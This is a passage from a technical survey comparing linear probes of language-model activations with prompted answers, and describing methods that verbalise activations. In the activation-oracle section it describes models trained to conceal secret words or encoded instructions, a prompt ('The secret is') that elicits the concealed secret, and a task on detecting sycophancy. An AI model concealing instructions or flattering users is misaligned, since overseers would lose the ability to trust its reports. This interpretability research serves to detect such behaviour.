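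The choice of introduction also affected comparisons between models. Noël scored each direction on 400 separate prompts by how far its AUC was from 0.5 at the best layer. When the ordinary introduction was about an agent in the middle of a job, the score rose from 0.170 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 0.217 in the 7B model. When it was about a private chat and the test introduction stayed the same, the score fell from 0.242 to 0.188. The score tended to rise with model size for 21 of the 36 pairs of introductions and to fall for the other 15. Someone who trains a probe on a single prompt could therefore find that the probe–prompt gap grows or shrinks with scale, depending on the wording. The scores are also poor evidence of the concept itself, because a classifier that only counts words separates the 400 prompts with an AUC of 0.993.

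These findings are compatible with those of Waldis and colleagues, because the two studies vary different things. In Waldis and colleagues' study, a grammatical error is part of the text, which stays the same when the instruction changes. In Noël's design, the introduction supplies the concept. A supervised trial and a public benchmark are different situations, so even a model that represented both accurately would produce different directions. Noël shows that a difference-of-averages probe depends heavily on the prompt used to build it, but not that prompts change how a model encodes a property of a fixed text.

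*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives more direct evidence of such a change. Information that a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and the reverse. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic information mostly stayed the same. A factuality probe trained on the opening turns would then misclassify the relevant information later. The probe's direction may always have tracked what counts as true in the current conversation, rather than truth itself. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also reports several limits on how universal truth directions are.

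Trained probes can also transfer poorly. They did so from one wording of a question to another in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, and under social pressure in *Not Just RLHF*. Both studies changed the question or the evidence in the prompt as well as the phrasing, so neither isolates the effect of an instruction.

How badly a probe transfers should depend on how the prompt changes the activations. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) treat a prompt as a geometric transformation of the representations of whatever follows it, and ask which class of transformation best explains its effect. If a prompt adds the same vector c to every activation, a probe's score changes from w·h + b to w·h + w·c + b. Every item's score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking is unchanged and only the threshold is wrong. If the prompt rotates the activations, the probe may no longer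 rank items correctly, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

### Telling a model what to think about

A prompt can also add a concept unrelated to the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey built a vector for each word with the "Tell me about" prompts that Anthropic's J-space study also used, and measured its cosine similarity with the activations at the sentence's tokens as the model wrote them.

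About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation was strong when the prompt said to think about the word and much weaker, though still slightly above zero, when the prompt said not to. Both prompts contain the word, so its presence can't explain the difference. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word had about the same effect as the direct instruction. Prompts that mentioned the word in positive or negative phrases, without asking the model to think about it, produced a much smaller difference or none.

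The effect also appears in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. In all of them, telling the model to think about a word raised that word's representation above the level for unrelated words. The size of the effect showed no clear trend with model size. In the two largest Qwen3 models, the representation faded by the final layer. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models still assigned a high probability to copying the sentence correctly, apart from its last token.

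This shows that prompts can do more than direct the readout. The instruction changed the activations while leaving the written sentence almost untouched, so a probe for aquariums could detect the concept even when the output never mentions it. Similarly, the character count in Anthropic's study entered the J-space when a question required it. But Lindsey measured activations at the tokens the model was writing, where Waldis and colleagues also found that prompts have the most influence. So the experiment doesn't show that an instruction changes how a model encodes a text it is reading. It may only show that attention carries a word forward from the instruction, more strongly when the instruction calls for it, which would be simple enough for a model with 0.3 billion parameters.

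### One belief moved by prompts and by steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples in a prompt and steering both change one internal quantity, the model's belief in a concept. They treat this belief as a probability that the model updates by Bayes' rule. Examples count as evidence for the concept, and steering changes how likely the concept was before any evidence. Since Bayes' rule adds evidence in log odds, the two effects should add up:

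log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial log odds. The constants a and γ set how strongly steering and the examples affect the log odds. When α is positive, each additional example has a smaller effect than the last. The sigmoid of the log odds gives the probability that the model behaves as the concept predicts.

With the invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds without steering (m = 0) reach zero when √N = 6, so the concept becomes more likely than not after 36 examples. This takes 16 examples with m = 1 and only 4 with m = 2. At 16 examples, raising m from 0 to 2 moves the probability from 12% to 88%, so a modest change in steering can look like a sudden switch in behaviour.

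The main experiments tested five personas on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given statement, and the prompts contained up to 128 in-character answers. The researchers fitted the four constants for each persona, then predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 for the answer probabilities and was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the model adopts the persona.

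If this account is right, a prompt changes something a probe could detect, and a probe trained on prompts without examples would measure a different belief from the one that influences the answer. However, this belief is about which persona to adopt, not whether a particular statement is true or grammatical. It resembles a task vector, which also determines how the model treats the next question.

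The formula could fit this closely even if the model has no single internal belief. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to answers averaged over many prompts, and the log odds of two answer words are the answer margin. Examples and steering could act in different parts of the model and add up only in that margin. The data do rule out a simple version of this alternative, a constant push towards one word, because the answer that matches the persona is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half.

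Other findings limit the account. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, its effect stopped following the formula when the steering was too strong, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Steering vectors built from prompts with several examples were weaker than vectors of the same length built from a single question, and Bigelow and colleagues can't yet explain why. The formula also assumes that a given amount of steering changes the log odds equally in every context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so the assumption may hold only for prompts as uniform as a long list of examples for one persona.

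### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies applies one probe to the same items under several prompts and also tests which positions affect the answer. An experiment could do both with a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The prompts would put the instruction before the text or after it, replace it with examples, or ask an unrelated question. For each prompt, the researcher would train one probe on the other prompts and another on that prompt alone, then test both on new items. The probes should read the text's tokens and the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything that could reveal its answer.

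The interventions would use items that the model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another. In the failing run, the researcher would replace the activations at the text's tokens with those from the successful run, and in a separate test replace only the activation at the last position. For the probes on the text's tokens, three results would be easy to interpret:

| Probe trained on the other prompts | Probe trained on the failing prompt | Replacement that corrects the answer | What the failing prompt changed |
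| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Last position only | The readout |
| Fails | Succeeds | Text's tokens | The form of the encoding |
| Fails | Fails | Text's tokens | Whether the model encodes the concept |

With the first result, the probe and the answer would measure the same state, and any of the views that place the failure after the encoding could explain it. With the second, much of the gap might disappear if the model received the text in a form that its later layers can use. With the third, the failing run would contain no encoded concept for the model to express, and a gap measured with a probe from another prompt would be an artefact.

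The replacements need two safeguards. The first is to make them in the middle layers and have the successful run answer "True" or "False" while the failing run answers "Yes" or "No", to avoid transferring the other run's answer. If the failing run then gives the correct answer as "Yes" or "No", the activation carried the judgement and not the word. The second safeguard is to swap activations between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence under the same prompt. If that doesn't change the answer either, the probe may be reading something at the text's tokens that the model doesn't use under any prompt.

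## Do better prompts, reasoning, scale and training close the gap?

Each remedy for a probe–prompt gap also tests a possible cause. If rewording the question gets a correct answer, the model could already use the concept, and the original wording caused the gap. If the model answers correctly only after reasoning, a single pass through its layers was probably not enough. A gap that remains after rewording, repeated sampling and reasoning must have another cause, such as the labels used to train the probe or a form of encoding that the model doesn't use to produce its output.

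### Rewording the question

Changing the prompt closes some gaps. Four worked examples recentred Qwen3-0.6B's threshold on the logic task, and Lu and colleagues removed most of Qwen3-14B's gap on sentences like "John promised Mary to leave" by averaging over both orders of the options. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested older models with many prompts for each fact and found that they hold more facts than the best single template reveals. Measuring a gap with one prompt therefore tends to overstate how much a model is unable to say.

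When researchers search for a better prompt, the prompt itself may learn some of the answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, adjusted the vectors that the model receives in place of words until the model gave the right answers to a set of training facts. With these prompts, the model got an additional 6.4% of the facts right in LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences. The researchers then asked whether the prompts had learned some of those answers.

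If most of the training facts about people's native languages have "French" as the answer, the optimised vectors could push the model towards "French" for everyone. The model would then often be right about new people without recalling anything. Hewitt and Liang raised much the same objection to probes, and the same kind of control works here. If a researcher optimises a prompt for a model with random weights, any accuracy it reaches must come from the training facts. Comparing an optimised prompt with a probe is fair, since both learn from labels, but a prompt that matches a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model could have stated the concept unaided.

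### Sampling a thousand answers

A model might encode the right answer but fail to give it because sampling is partly random. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question and one way of scoring answers,

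K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

K is close to an AUC calculated within a single question, and it equals 1 when the score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

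One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Gemma's results were:

| Score | What it measures | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer probability | How likely the model is to write the answer | 3 of 8 |
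| Length-adjusted probability | The same, averaged over the answer's tokens | 2 of 8 |
| Verification | The probability of "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | A linear classifier on the activations for the question and answer together | 8 of 8 |

The probe beat the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. (A rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would be a relative gap of 40%.) The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

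The probe has an advantage over a model that must produce the answer, because it is given the answer and only has to recognise it. The verification prompt also includes the answer, so it is the fairer comparison, and it gave the best external score throughout. For Llama, the probe's lead over the two probability scores was considerably larger than its lead over verification. Much of Llama's gap is therefore between producing an answer and recognising one, and a prompt can already get the model to recognise answers.

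For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates for these questions. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one.

A score that ordered the candidates at random would also do this a fifth of the time if there were four wrong answers, and 9% of all questions is about a sixth of those with no correct sample. Questions about spouses probably drew many more than four names, which would make luck an unlikely explanation there. The probe's training also made this result less likely, because its positive examples were mostly the model's own first choices and its negative examples came from more random sampling. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked these very unlikely ones low.

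The ranking was less useful for choosing an answer. A probe can order most pairs correctly and still rank a wrong answer first. Averaged over the three models, picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least, from 22.7% to 23.7% without the added answers and 27.6% with them.

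Sampling 1,000 times is also a weaker test than it seems. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so its absence mainly confirms that its probability is low. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording for each question to limit computation, so although the result rules out bad luck in sampling, the prompt may still have been poorly chosen.

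### Letting the model reason first

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, varying the wording and the amount of reasoning. Since they couldn't see inside the commercial models, they defined encoding and knowing by behaviour. A model encodes a fact if it can supply the fact, without reasoning, when the prompt contains the source article up to the point where the fact appears. It knows the fact if it can answer four questions about it without the article. Two of the questions follow the article's direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

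GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Models like these failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, and still failed to recall 11% to 12% with it.

Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. If it answered each question correctly 92% of the time, with unrelated errors, it would answer all four correctly for only 72% of facts. The stricter standard isn't the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its encoded facts even on the questions in the article's direction.

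Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests comparing questions that stayed close to the article's phrasing with natural rephrasings. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, and GPT-5's recall fell to 74% on them. But when the models had to choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder. The models could recognise answers they couldn't produce, as in *Inside-Out*.

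When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of facts they hadn't encoded. Their answers also became more consistent, so the gain didn't come from more varied guesses. Recalling each fact takes a single step, so the models probably didn't work most of them out from other facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has stored.

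They suggest that hidden knowledge like that in *Inside-Out* may surface in the right context. A researcher could test this by putting the source article's text before each question on which Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first an answer that the model never sampled. If the models then gave the answer, the original prompt had lacked a cue, and the output could read the fact. If they still failed, there would be a much stronger case that the fact is encoded in a form that the output doesn't read.

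Calderon and colleagues used no probes, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning recovers the same facts a probe would find. No study discussed here compares a probe with a prompt on the same items in a frontier model from 2026.

Reasoning helps much less when the model has nothing to recall. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. They made the 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section. On 67% of questions, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The correct answer was usually missing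 from the candidates the model considered likely before reasoning, which suggests missing knowledge more than a failure of recall.

### Telling the model that it made a mistake

A probe can also trigger a second attempt. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471, and read its activations at the equals sign. One of their probes treats the digits 0 to 9 as points around a circle. It takes two weighted sums of the activation, uses them as coordinates, and converts the resulting angle into a digit:

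θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

digit = 10θ/2π

The circular probe reads each digit as an angle, so half a turn gives 5, and 9 lies next to 0. A probe that predicted the digit from one weighted sum did badly, but one with separate weights for each digit did about as well as the circular probe.

The researchers chose the sums so the model got half of them wrong. The better probes still identified the correct first digit more than 90% of the time in the last layers. Even if all the probes' mistakes fell on sums the model got wrong, they would still have been right on about 80% of those.

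Such a probe might do the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5, where they could already recover each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes could add, they should have been able to give the sum from that layer, but only probes at much later layers could. The researchers favour the explanation that the late layers hold a partial, noisy version of the right answer, which the probe then refines.

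The researchers then tested word problems that Gemma solved in written steps. A detector trained only on plain sums flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, the researchers added a message saying that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. The best messages corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 wrongly flagged steps unchanged. Messages that insisted more strongly that the step was wrong corrected fewer errors.

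Probes trained on steps like these recovered the correct first digit 80% to 90% of the time, so the answer was probably still readable when the model failed again. It usually did fail again, even after a warning, so lack of a warning was not the main problem. The study doesn't report how often the model corrects itself when it retries a flagged step without a warning, so some of the 21 corrections might have happened anyway.

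### Correcting stated confidence

Sarfati and colleagues also compared the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's stated confidence with that of a probe trained to predict whether the model's forecasts would be correct. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of forecasts with similar confidence. The error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model. Forecasts that the model gave a 93% chance were right 70% of the time, and those it gave a 75% chance were right 44% of the time.

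The probe and the stated confidence told right forecasts from wrong ones almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Only the scale of the stated confidence was off, a problem similar to a badly placed threshold. The probe had learned its scale from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Someone with the same outcomes could replace each stated 93% with 70% and each 75% with 44%, and get much of the improvement without looking at the activations. The title's claim about what forecasters "know but don't say" is therefore stronger than this comparison supports.

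Two general-purpose models without such forecasting training gave better evidence. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUC was 0.783 and the stated confidence's was 0.691. When the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning had already revealed a probability, the difference remained, at 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). Rescaling the stated numbers could not close that gap. In a similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference was 0.055, with an interval that included zero.

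The forecaster's written reasoning left out more than its answers did. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those cases the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. Since the answer also reflected the change, the gap here is between the probe and the written reasoning.

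### Larger models

On Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, the probe's lead over the answer margin almost vanished as models grew, but recall of facts follows a different pattern. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failures to recall encoded facts became more common, reaching as much as 40% of all facts without reasoning and 33% with it. A larger model stores more facts that it can fail to retrieve, so any gap between probes and prompts on facts could widen with size.

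Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model, also had more trouble recalling rare facts than encoding them. It encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

### How training makes a fact retrievable

An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggests why a model might store a fact but be unable to retrieve it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on only these biographies, then on questions and answers about half the people. Finally, they tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half.

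Models trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, could reproduce the texts but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Models trained on five biographies per person, with varied wording and shuffled sentences, answered 96.6% correctly. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed to answer the questions after training on single biographies 1,350 times each.

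Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where the models encoded each fact. In models trained on a single biography per person, a probe reading activations early in the text predicted the person's employer only about 2% of the time, but its accuracy rose to nearly 100% at the word just before the employer's name. These models had apparently learned to continue a sequence of birth date, city and university rather than to connect the employer with the person. In models trained on varied biographies, a probe could recover all six facts almost perfectly before the text stated any of them.

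Whether these models show a gap therefore depends on where the probe reads. The probe fails near the person's name but succeeds just before the employer, while the question fails either way. A prompt that recites the biography up to the employer should also succeed. Calderon and colleagues use this kind of prompt to test whether a model has encoded a fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li used small models and artificial texts, but their account fits the later results on rare facts if those facts appear in fewer forms in the training text. Timing also matters. When the question-and-answer pairs were part of the original training, accuracy on the held-out people reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Training a finished model to follow instructions may not help in the same way, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* found that it made recall worse.

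### Abilities that prompts reach late

During training, a model can acquire an ability before ordinary prompts can elicit it. Park, Okawa and colleagues showed this in small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024). They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. The prompt was a list of numbers that specified size and colour.

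With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. Strengthening the component for "blue" inside the model made all five succeed from about 6,000 steps. The same change did not help earlier in training, so it isn't enough on its own to make the circle blue. Copying the part of the finished model that processes the prompt into an earlier version also worked from about the same point, which suggests that the last stage of training mainly connects the prompt to an ability the model already has.

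Exaggerating the colour in the prompt worked as early in training as changing the activations, so some prompts could elicit the ability when ordinary ones could not. In a harder test with photographs of faces, the model never produced a woman with a hat from an ordinary prompt in two million training steps, while changing its activations began to work after about 500,000.

These are image models with simple inputs, so the finding may not carry over to language. The function vector that made Gemma 2 2B continue abstract patterns without examples is a similar case, but that experiment used a finished model, so it doesn't show whether ordinary prompts could do the same after further training.

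Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with the model's output before and after training, using Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. In the original model, a probe for whether an answer was correct had an AUC of 0.894. The best output measure, the probability of the tokens the model had written, reached 0.752. The researchers then trained the model to solve problems and state its confidence accurately. The probe's AUC rose to 0.929 and the output's to 0.865, which cut the difference from 0.143 to 0.064. Training therefore seems to have closed more than half of the gap. But the two versions of the model wrote different answers to the same questions, so some of the change may reflect how easy each set of answers was to judge.

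## Can a model be prompted to decode its own activations?

Researchers need new labelled examples to train a probe for each concept. They can prompt a model about any concept without such examples, but they see only what reaches its output. Several methods combine the two approaches. A researcher saves an activation from one run, inserts it into a prompt in another run, and asks the model what the activation encodes. If this worked reliably, researchers could read out many concepts without training a probe for each. They could also test whether the model's own layers can translate an encoded concept into words when an ordinary prompt fails to elicit it.

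The model that produced the activation is called the target, and the model that describes it is the verbaliser. They are often copies of the same model.

### Asking without any training

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, train nothing. The researcher saves the target's activation at one token, usually the last, and writes a second prompt such as "What is the name of the city?" or "The name of the city is". While the verbaliser processes this prompt, the researcher replaces one of its activations with the saved one, and the verbaliser then continues the text. Inserting the activation after the final layer, where only the unembedding remains, amounts to the logit lens. If the target and verbaliser are different models, the researcher must first fit a linear map from the target's activations to the verbaliser's.

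Because there is no training, the verbaliser can't have learned answers from labels, but it can still add facts that the activation doesn't encode. Suppose an activation encodes only "England" and the second prompt is a question about a capital city. The verbaliser would probably write "London" whether or not the target had retrieved London.

The usual scoring is also generous. Researchers insert the activation into each of the verbaliser's layers in turn and count the result as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer, which gives a 32-layer model 32 attempts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested Patchscopes this way in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy averaged 0.38. When they took the activation from one fixed layer and inserted it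 only into the first layer, the average fell to 0.10.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

LatentQA, introduced by Pan and colleagues in 2024, trains the verbaliser. It uses conversations in which a hidden instruction tells the assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The verbaliser receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the instruction, so they know the right answer and can train the verbaliser to give it.

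Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two kinds of training data. The first consists of yes–no questions, such as whether a statement is true, made from seven classification datasets. In the second, the verbaliser receives up to 20 activations from a text and has to write the words that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. They call the resulting models activation oracles.

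An oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled so that the two have the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10), then h has length 5, the scaled v is (0, 5), and h′ = (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes, including the difference between two activations.

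Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One group of Gemma 2 9B models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On a Llama model that followed an encoded instruction while concealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. Because the researchers trained the models to withhold the information, we know why their answers left out what their activations encoded. Prompting could also get around that training. The best prompting method was to have the model complete a user message beginning "The secret is", and it did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

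An oracle is not trained to indicate when an activation doesn't contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low, and it can make a plausible guess from the question alone. An oracle may also reconstruct the target's text from the activations and answer from that text, a problem known as text inversion.

An oracle's answers can have the same faults as other prompted answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. On one task, detecting whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its answer margin had an AUC of 0.83. Qwen3-0.6B's answers to logic problems were miscalibrated in the same way, but towards YES. A researcher who read only the oracle's answers could wrongly conclude that the activations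 didn't encode the concept.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps to identify guesses. In Bauer and colleagues' tests on the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left an answer for only 19.4% of the items. Agreement doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the samples, since an oracle that always answers "No" would also agree with itself every time.

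### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder has no questions to answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together at Anthropic. A verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. A reconstructor sees only z and tries to produce the original activation. Both models start as copies of the target, and training aims to minimise the average squared error

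‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, where it receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

A description can succeed at this task without being true or even readable. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read unfinished texts and list what a language model might be thinking about where each one stopped. They trained both models on these lists before the main training. After this first stage, the reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after the main training they explained 60% to 80%.

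The two models might develop a private code. But when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. The researchers could also change a model's behaviour by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose second line usually ended in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

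That edit might only have promoted the word "mouse". In a second test, the model was told to give a random odd number but also that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd numbers more common, and worked better than steering in a random direction. The edited words don't name the answer, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used.

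The details of the descriptions are often wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent 2026 study, found that the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, and its claims about specific details 24% of the time. To test how much the initial descriptions matter, the researchers also trained two autoencoders on Qwen 2.5 7B, one prepared in the usual way and one on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

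| Preparation | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual descriptions | 70% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 68% | 0.7% |

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a description is true. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. The reconstructor may also learn which false claims go with which texts. Training did remove content that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial description, it disappeared within 100 training steps. The study used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and its usual autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the comparison may differ for larger models.

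The methods differ in what they train, and so in what they might add to a description:

| Method | What the researcher trains | What the verbaliser could invent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Nothing, if target and verbaliser are the same model | Facts it recalls itself, or a likely continuation of the prompt |
| LatentQA, activation oracles | A verbaliser, on questions with known answers | A plausible answer to the question, or an inference from reconstructed text |
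| Natural language autoencoders | A verbaliser and a reconstructor | Details in the style of its first training descriptions, true or not |

### Whose knowledge the description contains

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalisers convey privileged information, meaning information about the target model that nobody could learn by reading its input text or prompting it. They tested Patchscopes and LatentQA's training method on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B.

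They began with the six kinds of fact described above, which earlier researchers had used as benchmarks. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question but no activations. On Llama, this copy averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA verbaliser. On Ministral, it averaged 0.68 and the verbaliser 0.61. A score on these benchmarks therefore can't establish that a verbaliser extracts anything from the activations beyond the input text. The comparison also doesn't show that it extracts only the text, because the target and verbaliser were copies of the same model and had learned the same facts. The verbaliser would give the same answers whether it read the target's knowledge or recalled its own.

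In a second experiment, Li and colleagues showed that the text can be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at one layer, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstructed text and the question. The Llama again averaged 0.64, so reconstructing the text could by itself account for the verbaliser's score.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with a favourite food, a favourite sport and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. The verbaliser had never seen them. There were three versions of the data, and the scores below are for Llama when asked about a person's country:

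| Invented people | Ordinary model, text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbaliser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes that fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| The same attributes, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first version, a name can suggest a country, so the verbaliser could guess the country from the name. Its accuracy fell sharply once the attributes were shuffled. Its answers also matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, even though the target had learned the shuffled ones. In the third version, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

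The zeros show that the methods failed to recover what the target had learned, but the facts may not have been readable in the activations that the verbaliser received. On a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe averaged only 0.25, and a verbaliser also trained on invented biographies scored 0.24. Since the probe recovered so little, even a perfectly faithful verbaliser might have done badly.

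The reverse experiment avoids this difficulty. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the invented people. A faithful verbaliser should then have been right only by chance. The LatentQA verbaliser averaged 0.27 across the six attributes and reached 0.45 on favourite foods. Patchscopes averaged 0.37, but with many attempts per question. The descriptions gave facts that the target had never learned, so at least some of them must have come from the verbaliser. This is the strongest result in the study, though with ten or fewer possible answers, guessing would account for part of the score.

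In their paper on activation oracles, Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this test by building their own, with 100 people and shuffled attributes. They trained the targets, but not the oracles, on the biographies. The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, and untrained verbalisers about 5%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles had never learned these facts, so the improvement suggests that they read some of them from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also question how firmly the targets had learned the facts, because the targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts appeared in yes–no questions.

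Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce text inversion by improving the training data. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle receives only activations from the first part, so it has to predict how the reasoning continues. Of their changes, switching to these questions improved the oracle's benchmark score the most.

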